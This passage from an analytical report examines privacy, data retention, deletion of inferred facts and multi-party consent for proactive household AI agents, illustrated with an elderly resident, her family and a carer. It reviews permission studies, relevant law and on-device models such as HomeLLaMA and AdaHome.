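The data about Ruth's nights, however, comes from sensors, and she may never speak to the agent. If she turns up a Nest thermostat by hand at two in the morning, the change doesn't appear in the activity history that Google shows its customers, and turning off the activity controls doesn't stop Google from collecting it. Google deletes this kind of data when the customer deletes the account. It keeps camera footage for a period that depends on the subscription, such as 5, 10, 30 or 60 days. The help page for the written descriptions of that footage lists no separate period for them. Google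 says it keeps video, audio and sensor readings from the home separate from advertising.

Some of these rules exist because companies kept too much data. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking a children's privacy law with Alexa. According to their complaint, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and, when parents asked it to delete them, failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also required it to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from training its algorithms on data that parents had asked it to delete. Amazon now removes children's profiles after 18 months without activity, unless a parent opts out.

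At the same time, the FTC brought a second case, against Ring, Amazon's camera company. It alleged that Ring had let every employee and hundreds of contractors view customers' private videos, and that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

### Police, courts and thieves

Others may demand the data a company keeps. After a man was found dead in a hot tub in Bentonville, Arkansas, in 2015, police obtained a warrant for recordings from the homeowner's Amazon Echo. Amazon resisted, partly on free-speech grounds, until the homeowner agreed to release them in 2017. Investigators also relied on the house's smart water meter, which had logged 140 gallons between 1 and 3 a.m. They took this as a sign that someone had washed down the patio. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge.

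In 2018 a judge in New Hampshire ordered Amazon to hand over recordings from an Echo in a house where two women had been killed. Police don't always need a court order. In July 2022 Amazon told Senator Edward Markey that Ring had given police footage 11 times that year without the owner's consent, in cases it judged to be emergencies.

The water meter is the closest of these examples to a proactive agent, because nobody had spoken to it and investigators drew a conclusion from an ordinary reading. An agent's memory could contain both the reading and the conclusion. If Ruth changed her will and a relative challenged it, an entry saying "Ruth has dementia" might look like an independent observation made at the time, although the agent had only guessed. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which examines OpenAI's web agent, raises the broader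 concern that governments will seek access to the new collections of personal data these tools create.

Attackers can get private information by logging in to a customer's account, without breaking into the company's systems. In the Ring case, the FTC said that attackers had got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers, in many cases with passwords stolen elsewhere. Some used the cameras' speakers to threaten people in their homes, including elderly people. Someone who got into Ben's account would have the agent's summaries as well as the footage, and could search them to learn when Ruth was alone. Keeping the data inside the house would protect it from a breach at the company, but not from someone who has Ben's password.

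### Keeping less, and keeping it apart

A retention limit reduces what any of these people can get. At Google's default of 18 months, the history would cover about 550 of Ruth's nights. The agent needs perhaps half an hour of readings to act on an unattended hob, and a few weeks of them to tell an unusual night from a normal one. A two-week limit would leave 14 nights to steal, but it would also give the agent less evidence of what is normal for her.

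The retention limit works only if it also covers the agent's conclusions. Suppose the agent deletes its readings after 14 days but writes a weekly summary based partly on the previous one. The claim "Ruth wanders at night" could then stay in the summaries for years after she started sleeping soundly. The agent should delete each conclusion when it deletes the evidence for it, even if it has since repeated that conclusion in a newer summary.

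Separate memories would help limit disclosure inside the family. The agent would keep information about Ruth's nights in a store that it may search when dealing with Ruth, but not when writing to the cousin or answering Ben. In an emergency, it could still tell Ben that his mother may need help tonight, without telling him about the previous five nights.

This is harder with sensors than with conversations, because the agent can mistake Ben for his mother. Google warns that its bedside sleep tracker may attribute a nearby person's coughs and snores to the user. Some facts are also about two people. "Ruth woke Ben at two" describes his night as well as hers, and leaving it out of his store would make his record wrong.

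### Deleting what the agent concluded

Suppose Ruth learns about the recordings and Ben deletes them for her. The next morning the agent may still offer to remind her about the hob, because it stored its conclusion in a separate entry when it processed the recordings.

Amazon is fairly explicit about what can survive a deletion:

| What the customer deletes | What Amazon may keep |
|---|---|
| Recordings, transcripts and typed requests | Preferences, reminders, and records of what Alexa did |
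| A shared document, such as a hospital letter | Text from it, descriptions of its pictures and summaries |
| Connected-device history, through automatic deletion | Patterns, such as a light that is often on in the evening |
| Data that Amazon has already used for training | The systems it trained |

Customers want some of this. Someone who deletes the recording of "remind me to take my tablets at eight" probably still wants the reminder. But a rule that keeps "this light is often on in the evening" could also keep "this hob is often on at night", which is the fact Ruth wanted to remove.

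To delete derived facts properly, the agent would have to record where each one came from. The entry "Ruth is often up at two" would link to the nights that support it, and the profile entry about her memory would link to that entry. When Ruth deletes a night, the software follows the links and reworks each conclusion from the remaining records. The agent may still conclude that she is often up if she deletes one night of five, but the software should remove both entries if she deletes all five.

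Deleting only the conclusion doesn't work either. In one test, Huang and colleagues removed the condition's name from the assistant's memory but left the surrounding facts, such as a list of insulin and glucose monitors. With the privacy instruction, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the records could name the condition. An agent that erased "dementia" but kept its records of the nights, the hob and the glasses in the fridge could reveal Ruth's condition just as easily. A standing order never again to infer that Ruth has dementia would keep the diagnosis out of her profile, but anyone who read the order would learn what the agent had suspected.

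Deleting information also doesn't remove copies the agent has already sent. Amazon's deletions don't cover information that the developers of connected services have kept, and Ben's messages stay on his phone. But if the software also linked each fact to the messages and orders that used it, Ruth could at least find out who had received it.

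## Whose consent counts, and how it is asked for

A record of who has received facts about Ruth helps her only after those facts have been shared. Asking for her consent first would protect her better. But Ana and Ben set up the agent, so the software has probably shown a consent request to only one of them, once, on a phone screen.

### Sensing, inference and action

Consent to a household agent can cover three separate things: what it may sense, what it may infer and what it may do.

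| | What someone agrees to | Example in Ruth's house | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The agent collects a kind of data in a particular place | A motion sensor in the kitchen at night | Everyone who enters the room |
| Inference | It draws conclusions of a particular kind | Whether the hob is unattended, or whether Ruth's memory is failing | The person the conclusion is about |
| Action | It does something with the data or the conclusion | Turning off the hob, or messaging Ben | Anyone the action touches, including the subject of a message |

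Ruth could reasonably accept some of these and refuse others. She might allow the motion sensor and let the agent turn off the hob, but not let it draw conclusions about her health. Or she might be glad if the agent noticed a run of bad nights and mentioned it to her, as long as it didn't tell Ben.

People make such distinctions when they can see the inferences. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories and linked each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users judged 215 of these inferences. They were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was accurate but they didn't want the system to infer it. Some wanted a wrong inference removed. Others accepted an accurate one but wanted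 to limit who could use it, and they were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps than with the company running the chatbot.

Those users had chosen ChatGPT and typed the messages themselves. Ruth didn't choose the agent, and it draws its conclusions from how she moves around her own kitchen, so their curiosity is a poor guide to how she would react. But she may well share their view that drawing a conclusion is different from passing it on.

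### Agreeing in advance to unknown conclusions

At installation, Ana can read a list of the sensors and a list of the devices the agent may control. She can't know what the agent will infer, because that will depend on months of data it hasn't yet collected and on models the company may not have released.

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) call this the scope problem. They recount how the US retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving advertisements for baby products, and later discovered that she was pregnant. Shoppers may have known that Target recorded what they bought, but few could have guessed that buying cotton balls would help reveal a pregnancy.

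*From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) proposes asking people "Do you want to be modeled as Y based on X?" instead of asking them to share X. This question is clearer, but asking Ruth whether the agent may model her as having dementia could distress her. It would also reveal the suspicion that she has dementia, as would an order never to infer it.

The agent could instead ask which kinds of conclusions it may draw before it draws any. Ruth might allow conclusions about appliances and immediate danger but refuse any about illness, mood or memory. The agent would check each new conclusion against her choices before storing it. It would have trouble classifying borderline cases, since "gets up at two most nights" describes a routine but is also information about her health.

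Consent also goes out of date. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) objects to treating consent as a one-time deal when companies keep processing the data. If an update lets a camera describe sounds as well as pictures, Ruth's earlier agreement to the camera shouldn't cover the sounds. Withdrawing consent is difficult too, because the withdrawal may not reach other systems. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another agent may keep acting as if the consent were still in effect, and that recipients may already have stored the data.

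### Asking every time, by rule or by learning

A runtime permission is a request for approval made when a system is about to use data or act. It can be much more specific than an agreement made at installation, because the data already exist when the request is made. In *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022) tested how people would react to such requests from an always-listening assistant.

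Twenty-three pairs of people who already knew each other took part in the study, and about half of the pairs were spouses or partners. Over a video call, each pair talked about cooking dinner, planning a weekend and planning a holiday. A shared screen showed the assistant's suggestions, such as recipes, ticket prices and weather forecasts. A researcher played the assistant by following the conversation, running web searches and pasting in the results, usually after a delay of 5 to 25 seconds.

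Before an app could send any of the conversation over the internet, it needed permission. If someone wondered whether Hawaii was warm, for example, the weather app had to ask to share the word "Hawaii". Each pair tried three ways of answering such requests:

- **Every time:** the assistant asked about each piece of information.
- **By rule:** the pair could also choose to always allow or always deny an app a type of information, such as locations for the weather app.
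- **By learning:** the assistant asked once or twice for each app, then behaved as if it had learned the pair's preferences. No model did any learning, because the researchers wanted to test an ideal version.

Everyone found it annoying to be asked every time, even though the session lasted only five minutes. An agent that asked once every ten minutes would make 96 requests in a sixteen-hour day.

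A slight majority preferred learning to rules. Rules appealed to people who wanted more control or distrusted the automation, but nearly half of the participants found them confusing. Some couldn't tell whether "always allow" applied to one app or to every app that requested the same information. Others assumed a rule would expire at the end of the day.

In each session, an app with no role in the conversation, such as one for bedtime stories, asked for the last thing someone had said. Participants approved fewer than a quarter of these requests, but most requests from other apps. That is fairly good for a first encounter, but most of those who approved the irrelevant requests hadn't been paying attention or had got used to approving requests, and both problems could easily get worse over months at home. Most participants also took the strange requests for mistakes, like Siri mishearing someone,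 rather than attempts to collect their data.

Participants worried much more about what the assistant might do than about what would happen to their data. They feared, for example, that it might buy something, message a friend or cancel a dinner before the discussion ended. Even so, nearly all said they would use a proactive assistant.

When the researchers described someone reading out a credit card number near the assistant, only one participant thought the permissions alone would give enough protection. Yet most participants liked the idea of a system that approved every request automatically and let them review the decisions later. Only a minority had opened the review screen during the sessions, so people at home might rarely check what such a system had approved.

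Malkin and colleagues are inconsistent about how people felt about constant listening. They report in their results that it did not bother most participants, but say in their recommendations that most were uncomfortable with it. They recommend letting people turn listening on for particular conversations or short periods. This would suit a couple planning a holiday, but Ruth wouldn't think to turn it on before a fall. They also recommend requiring manual approval for any action beyond displaying information, and blocking financial and other sensitive topics by default, which would work better in her house.

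The study assumed that people could trust the assistant's provider with all the audio. The permissions restricted only what other companies' apps could send out, so the study didn't test how people would control the provider's own sensing or inferences.

The researchers also left out conflicts between members of a household, although several pairs raised them. Some worried that the assistant would give away a surprise party. Each pair shared one screen, and one person's spoken "allow" seems to have counted as permission from both. One participant thought that buying the device and having it at home was "almost like implicit consent", though that reasoning may not apply to Ruth, who has the device at home but didn't buy it.

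Spoken approval is also unreliable when several people live together. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants could mistake a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for the main user. If the agent asked Ruth whether it could share her sleep record, it could mistake a "yes" that Ben said into his phone for her answer and share the record.

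### When software predicts the answer

Since people dislike frequent requests, an agent could try to predict their answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide, in a series of scenarios, whether it could share particular data with tools such as a travel booking service. Participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

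The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. A language model used a person's earlier answers and details such as their age and attitude to privacy. A second program found people who had answered similarly and suggested what this person would choose.

The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, 94.4% were right. But these covered just 25.9% of the requests, so the person would have to decide the rest.

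Even the overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that predicted the answer "always" every time would have scored 69% on the test. Without any earlier answers from the person, the predictor scored 66.9%.

The system wrongly predicted approval for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. About one in fourteen of its predicted approvals was wrong. Its accuracy was lowest for smart homes, at 80.1%, mainly because it predicted refusal too often. The only smart-home tool in the study controlled lighting, so the result shows little about cameras or door locks.

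The test also left out every answer in which a participant told the assistant to check again next time. On average, participants gave such an answer to more than half of the requests for data that a task needed. In those cases they had said they wanted to be asked, so an automatic yes would go against their wishes.

An agent's guess that Ruth would say yes isn't consent and doesn't authorise it to act, even if the guess is correct. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent requires a "clear affirmative act". Family members rely on guesses about each other's wishes for small things, and Ruth probably won't mind if Ben finishes the milk. But if he gave her medical letters to a cousin because he was 94% sure she would agree, she could fairly complain that he hadn't asked.

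Ruth could, however, consent to the predictor itself, as someone might let a secretary answer routine letters. That would be real consent if she understood which requests it covered and could change her mind. A request unlike any she had answered before should still go to her. Wu and colleagues also suggest letting people decide uncertain requests and revoke earlier permissions.

Predictions are easier to justify when they lead the agent to hold back. If Ruth would probably refuse to share her sleep record, the agent can keep it private without asking her. If she can't answer in an emergency, a good estimate of her wishes is better than none. But the agent is then acting because she is in danger, so it shouldn't record the estimate as her permission.

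Software that learns people's preferences from their answers can misread those answers. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants who mistakenly believed that a task needed some data shared it about 78% of the time. The software could treat that mistake as a preference. It could also take a refusal as a wish for privacy, but Malkin and colleagues found that people often refused because they didn't need the help at that moment.

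### Partners, children and guests

Researchers who study permissions mostly ask the person who uses the assistant. Of the 118 risks that Chen and colleagues catalogued, only six arose in households and families, compared with 31 in organisations. Researchers have therefore rarely studied the people who live with an agent that someone else chose.

For a partner, the main question is whether they can object safely. Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, studied how abusive partners use technology, drawing on 89 survivors and professionals. Many abusers needed no technical skill because they used the ordinary screens and settings of a device or account they could already get into.

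A proactive agent could make this kind of control easier by reporting changes the abuser might otherwise miss. The kind of alert that notifies Ben of a change in his mother's routine could also notify an abuser that his partner has started packing at night. Permission requests wouldn't protect her if he controlled the account or stood beside her while she answered.

It would help if every adult could find out, without going through the account holder, who receives data about them. They should also be able to turn off sensing without alerting anyone. But turning it off silently would create a risk in Ruth's house, because Ben might believe the agent was still monitoring her. The app could show him that monitoring was off without showing who had turned it off, but in a home with only two people, he could easily guess.

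**Children** can't usually choose whether to live with an agent. Some parents in Malkin and colleagues' study wanted the assistant to ignore their children's voices, while others only wanted to restrict what it showed the children. Neither setting controls what the agent may learn about the child. A profile started when a boy is four could still affect how the agent treats him at fourteen, so he should be able to see it and delete parts of it well before he is an adult. The parents of a friend who comes to play may not know that the agent exists.

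**Guests** visit too briefly for a long explanation. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) points out that a household can't realistically get individual consent from everyone its devices affect, such as a delivery driver in a hurry. It proposes collective consent, in which a group decides together. This could work for a shared rule such as "no recording at dinner". But if the family voted on whether to monitor Ruth at night, Ana and Ben could outvote her, so each person would also need a veto over conclusions drawn about them.

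Companies mostly leave it to the owner to protect bystanders' privacy. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined English-language privacy policies from major brands. If the policies mentioned bystanders at all, they typically did so in obscure disclaimers that tried to make the owner responsible for them. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found similar neglect in apps. It recommends guest modes, reminders to delete recordings after a gathering, and a way for bystanders to request deletion themselves. When Joan comes for coffee, a guest mode that turned off the kitchen camera and microphones would protect her better than asking her to read a privacy policy.

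### Workers in someone else's home

The carer's situation differs from Joan's because the kitchen is her workplace and her income may depend on accepting the agent.

*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) examines the monitoring of domestic workers in Jordan, many of whom are migrants who can't change employers without written approval. The study combined 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, after Jordan passed a data protection law. The participants included workers, employers, regulators, labour lawyers and activists.

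One worker said of a camera, "Nobody asked me", and another said, "I cannot say anything". In 2022 employers mostly justified monitoring by citing safety and trust, but by 2025 some also argued that the law didn't forbid cameras in their homes. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that the law raised awareness of privacy but also gave employers a new way to defend surveillance. The later round included only seven employers and seven workers. It shows that some employers use this argument, but it can't establish that the law increased monitoring, because devices had also become more common.

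Domestic workers in Britain described similar worries in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026). They wanted employers to tell them about cameras and to leave them a private area for breaks. Many also saw advantages, because a recording could show they had done their work well or provide evidence in a dispute.

Professional caregivers disagree about being monitored. In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), caregivers reworked the design of an AI system that senses what happens during care. One thought rude clients would behave better on camera, while others worried about what the system would reveal about them. Several home aides were not allowed to use any bathroom in a client's home but sometimes did so anyway, and they feared that a feature for monitoring toilet use would expose them.

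In the bathroom example, an agent could harm the aide by enforcing an unreasonable rule that people used to ignore. Asking for her consent wouldn't be enough. She could agree to the sensor because she needs the job, then avoid the bathroom for an entire shift. It would be better if the system never recorded who used the bathroom.

One caregiver changed the design so that a worker who neglected her duties would get a reminder before the family received an alert. This gives the worker a chance to explain or correct a mistake. But the agent would still judge her work and might mistake a quiet conversation with Ruth for idleness.

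### Keeping an older person at home

Monitoring can give an older person more freedom if the alternative is a care home. Scientific American's *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia* cites surveys showing that older adults overwhelmingly prefer to stay in their own homes. It also quotes George Demiris, who leads a research centre on technology for ageing, as saying that such tools have the potential to "promote their independence". If a system that turns off a forgotten hob lets Ruth stay in her home for three more years, it has protected a choice that matters a great deal to her.

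Monitoring may also help when someone hides a problem. Michael Nassirian, a former Microsoft executive, started a monitoring company after his mother-in-law was hurt in a fall and told no one. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* that the company's system uses motion sensors without cameras and alerts relatives when a parent's routine changes.

But she may have had a reason for not telling anyone. Perhaps she feared that her family would make her move, or wanted to deal with the fall herself. A system that tells them anyway may get her treatment sooner, but it takes away her choice of whether to tell them.

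The journalist Steven Blum encountered both sides of this argument while caring for his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises Blum's essay about Sensi, a device that listens in his father's home and records coughs, toilet flushes and parts of private conversations. Blum wanted his father to stay at home, but when he defended that choice to a friend, she replied that in old age she would like "the right to fall down".

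Blum sought his 86-year-old father's consent, but in his essay he questions whether his father can really grasp what he is agreeing to. Nobody of any age can foresee every inference that could be drawn from months of household sound. Blum didn't fully anticipate his own reaction either. In the University of Georgia's repost of *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, he reads transcripts of his father's conversations and feels "like a spy".

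The disagreement depends largely on whether the older person can refuse. If Ben tells Ruth that she must accept the agent or move into a care home, her agreement shows only that she prefers the agent to a care home. The independence argument also justifies only the monitoring she needs to stay at home. It may justify a sensor on the hob, but it doesn't justify letting Ben read what she said to Joan over coffee.

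Dementia could eventually leave Ruth unable to make some of these decisions. Ben wouldn't automatically gain the right to make them for her, because consenting for another person requires recognised legal authority. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make a decision until someone establishes otherwise. The agent should never stop asking Ruth because of its own guess that she has dementia.

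### What the law covers

The EU's GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so Ana and Ben may be exempt when they run an agent for themselves. The company behind the agent isn't exempt, so it still needs a legal basis for processing Ruth's data.

The EU's Court of Justice limited the household exemption from data protection law in its *Ryneš* ruling of December 2014. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had installed a camera after attacks on his house. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The court decided that using a camera that covers public space, even partly, is not a purely household activity. The ruling interpreted an earlier directive, but the GDPR contains the same exemption. The ruling doesn't ban such cameras, because a homeowner may have a legitimate interest in protecting the family, but the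 owner must follow data protection law.

This ruling would cover a porch camera that films the pavement, but probably not a kitchen camera that films only the family. The carer's case is less clear, because Ana and Ben would have a weaker claim to the exemption if they used the recordings to manage an employee. European data protection regulators also doubt that workers can usually consent freely to monitoring by their employers.

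**Inferences about health.** The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, and explicit consent is one way to make its use lawful. In 2022 the Court of Justice decided that this protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The case concerned a partner's name that could reveal someone's sexual orientation, but the same reasoning could apply to data about Ruth's nights if the agent used them to infer an illness.

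Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 defines health data to include information that an algorithm infers from data unrelated to health. Companies must get separate consent to collect such data and to share it, unless they need to do so to provide what the person requested. Ruth could benefit from this law, but it might not protect the carer because it excludes people acting in an employment context.

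In the United States, federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees. About a dozen states are stricter. California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, for example, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree.

If the agent records Ruth talking to the carer while Ana is at work, at least one of the two speakers must agree under the federal rule, and both must agree in California. Ana's agreement isn't enough because she isn't part of the conversation. These laws protect conversations, so a household can't rely on them to limit readings from the motion sensor or the hob.

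**Faces and voices.** Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. The release must come from that person or their legal representative, so Ana couldn't agree on the carer's behalf. People can sue companies that ignore the rule. The EU's GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive when a system uses them to identify someone.

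American law requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting data online from a child under 13, if its service is aimed at children or it knows the user is a child. The case against Amazon over Alexa recordings was brought under this law. The Federal Trade Commission updated the rules in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The definition of personal information now includes voiceprints and facial templates. Parents must also be able to consent to a service without letting it share their child's data with other companies, unless the service depends on that sharing.

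Under the new rules, a company doesn't need a parent's consent to record a child's voice if it uses the recording only to answer the child's specific request and deletes it immediately. A proactive agent that listens when nobody has made a request can't use this exception.

In the EU, a child can consent to an online service without a parent from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 if a country has lowered the limit. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise consent. These rules give younger children no say in whether the family installs an agent.

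### What to tell and offer Ruth and the carer

Legal compliance would still leave Ana and Ben a good deal to explain. They should have these conversations before they turn anything on:

| | Ruth | The carer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Where each sensor is, what it detects, when it runs and how to turn it off | The same, before she accepts the job, including anything that records when she arrives and leaves |
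| Inference | The kinds of conclusion the agent may draw, with health, mood and memory off unless she turns them on | That the agent will not identify her by face or voice, or assess her work, without her separate agreement |
| Action | What it may do without asking, and whom it may contact if she doesn't answer | Whether it can send Ana and Ben anything about her, and how she can respond |
| Access | Her own account, where she can see, correct and delete what it holds about her | Copies of recordings of her, and a way to request deletion without using Ana's account |
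| Refusal | A smoke alarm and a hob with an automatic cut-off, which need no camera or profile | A sensor-free place for breaks and calls, and no loss of work for declining optional features |

Ruth should be able to have this conversation without Ben in the room. Someone she trusts could explain the settings with examples, such as "If you don't answer at two in the morning, should the agent ring Ben or Joan first?" That question is much easier to answer than one about sharing activity data. Ana could ask her again after a month, when Ruth knows what it is like to live with the agent.

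The carer's agreement will carry less weight because she is giving it to the people who pay her. Ana and Ben can rely on it less by limiting what the agent collects while she is there. If she works through an agency, it could agree the limits with the family in advance so she doesn't have to negotiate them alone. The carer could still ask for more recording, for instance if a relative of Ruth's had accused her of theft. Ruth would have to agree as well, since the camera would film them both.

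## Running smaller models inside the home

Ruth and the carer might accept a motion sensor in the kitchen but not want a company to receive its readings. Ana and Ben could then choose an agent with an on-device model, which runs on hardware in the home, so its input need not leave the house. The model would usually have to be a small model, which here means a language model with up to about 30 billion parameters that can run on hardware consumers can buy.

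The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. What a proactive agent takes in all day is sensitive.
2. Sending it to a company exposes it to the company's staff, to hackers and to courts.
3. A model in the house can do the work without sending it anywhere.
4. A model small enough to run there does the work well enough.

Data from a hob and a motion sensor are sensitive because they can reveal a great deal about Ruth's nights, but not all household data are equally sensitive. A family could keep the camera's images at home and still let the boiler's manufacturer see the water pressure.

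The more data a family sends out of the home, the more it is exposed. A family that makes ten requests a day sends 3,650 a year. An agent that sends a description of the kitchen every minute sends 525,600, nearly all of them from moments when nobody wanted anything. The harm also depends on what the company does with the data. Deleting each description within a second would leave the family at much less risk than keeping it for 18 months, but the family would normally have to trust the company's account of what it does.

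A local model doesn't have to send data out of the home, but the product around it may do so anyway. Small models may also make more mistakes than larger ones.

### Fitting a model into a house

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold them in memory, and the space they take up in bytes is

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

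Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and then round the numbers to save space:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |

At 4 bits, the smaller model would fit on many phones. The larger one would take up nearly all the memory of a 16 GB computer, so in practice it needs a good graphics card or a computer with more memory. Both also need some memory for the text and images they are processing. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so rounding to 4 bits loses some accuracy.

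Larger models also run more slowly, because an ordinary model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory to produce each fragment of a word. With 4-bit parameters and memory that delivers 60 GB a second, the 4-billion-parameter model can write at most 30 fragments a second, and the 30-billion-parameter model at most four. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each fragment, so they run faster than ordinary models of the same size, but they still need enough memory to hold all their parameters.

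A small model has less general knowledge than a large one, but a household agent doesn't need to know much about subjects unrelated to the home. Developers can also fine-tune a small model, which means training it further on a narrow task.

### HomeLLaMA and its decoy commands

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to work out which devices a vague command calls for. Before fine-tuning it, they gave one such command to both the small model and GPT-4. GPT-4 listed a wide range of relevant devices, while the small model mentioned only the lights and the music player.

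HomeLLaMA runs inside the home and needs less than 16 GB of graphics memory. Training its model on commands that people had shared online raised the model's score by less than 10%, so the researchers had GPT-4 expand 90 popular commands into about 14,000 and label each with the relevant devices from a list of 39. Fine-tuning on these took about eight hours on one consumer graphics card and required no data from the homes where the system would run.

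HomeLLaMA was tested on 100 commands with human labels. The score was the number of correct devices the system named, minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total it named. HomeLLaMA scored up to 0.55, which means that at its best about 78% of the devices it named were correct. That was close to the score of a system using GPT-3.5 and clearly better than two other local systems, but the systems using GPT-4 scored higher.

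The score also doesn't penalise omissions. A system that listed one correct device and left out five others would get full marks, which would be a serious gap in a test of whether an agent can make a kitchen safe.

If the user rejects HomeLLaMA's plan, it asks for permission to consult a cloud model. It keeps the user's profile and the details of the home on the local machine, and a component called PrivShield disguises the command:

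1. The local model removes names and other personal details and rewrites the command in plain, formal language.
2. It invents several unrelated commands as decoys.
3. PrivShield shuffles them all together, and only the local machine keeps a record of which one is real.
4. The cloud model writes a plan for every command.
5. PrivShield picks out the plan it needs, and the local model adapts it to the home.

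To test the decoys, Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an attacker and pick out the real command, using any patterns it noticed over successive rounds. Without decoys, the attacker always succeeds because there is only one command to pick. With 2, 4, 9 or 19 decoys, its reported success rates were far lower. More decoys made the attack harder, and so did a stronger local model, because its decoys sounded more like a person's commands. Seeing more rounds didn't help the attacker.

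The 100% figure makes the protection look better than it is. A fairer comparison is random guessing, which would succeed 33% of the time with two decoys and 5% with nineteen. The test commands also came from a general collection, not from one family with regular habits. If Ben asked about the hob every night, the real command would recur while the decoys changed, and a patient attacker could look for the repetition. Decoys also don't hide when a query is sent, so one sent at 02:15 still suggests that somebody is awake.

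HomeLLaMA reduces the risk further by consulting the cloud less often as it learns. If it consulted the cloud for 5% of commands and an attacker could identify 20% of those, the attacker would identify about 1% of the household's commands. In a trial with ten people over 25 days, use of PrivShield fell almost to zero by the fiftieth conversation. But each person spent only about 46 minutes with the system, on a laboratory computer.

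In a separate survey of 100 people, respondents trusted HomeLLaMA's privacy more than a cloud system's and nearly as much as a fully local system's. The survey measured only their perceptions of privacy.

HomeLLaMA is a reactive assistant that waits for a command. It also asks whoever is speaking for permission to send a question outside the house. If Ben asks for help with his mother at night, he decides whether to send the question, and his mother is not asked.

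### AdaHome on a £300 computer

The assistant in *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) runs a smaller model on much cheaper hardware. The model has 3 billion parameters and runs on a £200 to £300 computer with 16 GB of memory. The assistant has no cloud model to fall back on.

AdaHome first sorts commands into direct ones, such as "Turn on bedroom light", indirect ones, such as "The room is too hot", and ambiguous ones, such as "I want to relax", because people relax in different ways. It carries out direct commands without reasoning. For the others, the model writes a one-line draft of what the person seems to want before it chooses the devices. Software then checks that the devices and settings exist, and the user has to approve the plan if the command was ambiguous.

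The researchers tried 90 commands in a simulated home with 12 devices. They compared AdaHome with earlier designs, including Harmony, which reasons at length about every command, and ran the same small model in all of them:

| Command | AdaHome: success | AdaHome: time | Harmony: success | Harmony: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 86.7% | 10.5 s | 41.1% | 28.8 s |
| Indirect | 86.7% | 13.3 s | 65.6% | 30.7 s |
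| Ambiguous | 88.9% | 14.5 s | 92.2% | 32.9 s |

Harmony turned on something extra in 37.8% of the direct commands. AdaHome never did, and all its failures on direct commands were omissions. Long reasoning apparently gives a model this small more chances to make mistakes.

The study didn't test a large model, so its results don't show how much a family would lose by using a smaller one instead. For indirect and ambiguous commands, the researchers also used a larger language model to judge success. Its ratings agreed well with their own on a sample of 48.

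AdaHome learns preferences without retraining. It stores each plan the user confirms or corrects, and when a similar command comes up, it decides whether to turn a device on by taking a weighted vote of the stored plans. Each plan's weight halves in about a week. When simulated users had stable habits, AdaHome followed them 87.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a system that pasted past interactions into the prompt. AdaHome can learn only whether a device should be on or off, so it couldn't learn that a resident likes the kitchen at 20 degrees.

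An old vote loses its influence on what AdaHome does, but the record stays on the computer. If Ruth turned on the hob at two every night last winter, someone might still be able to read those entries.

Lim and colleagues list two remaining risks: the assistant may misread a command and operate the wrong device, or it may adapt too quickly to a temporary change. A ten-second delay would annoy most people waiting for a light, but it would matter much less for an unattended pan, since the oil in the HomeLoop simulation took 170 seconds to ignite. But AdaHome wouldn't detect the pan by itself, because it too acts only on commands.

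### Coco and deciding when to speak

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, which acts without being asked but observes a desktop computer, not a home. The team built it at NVIDIA, which makes the hardware it runs on, with researchers at Stanford, MIT and OpenAI.

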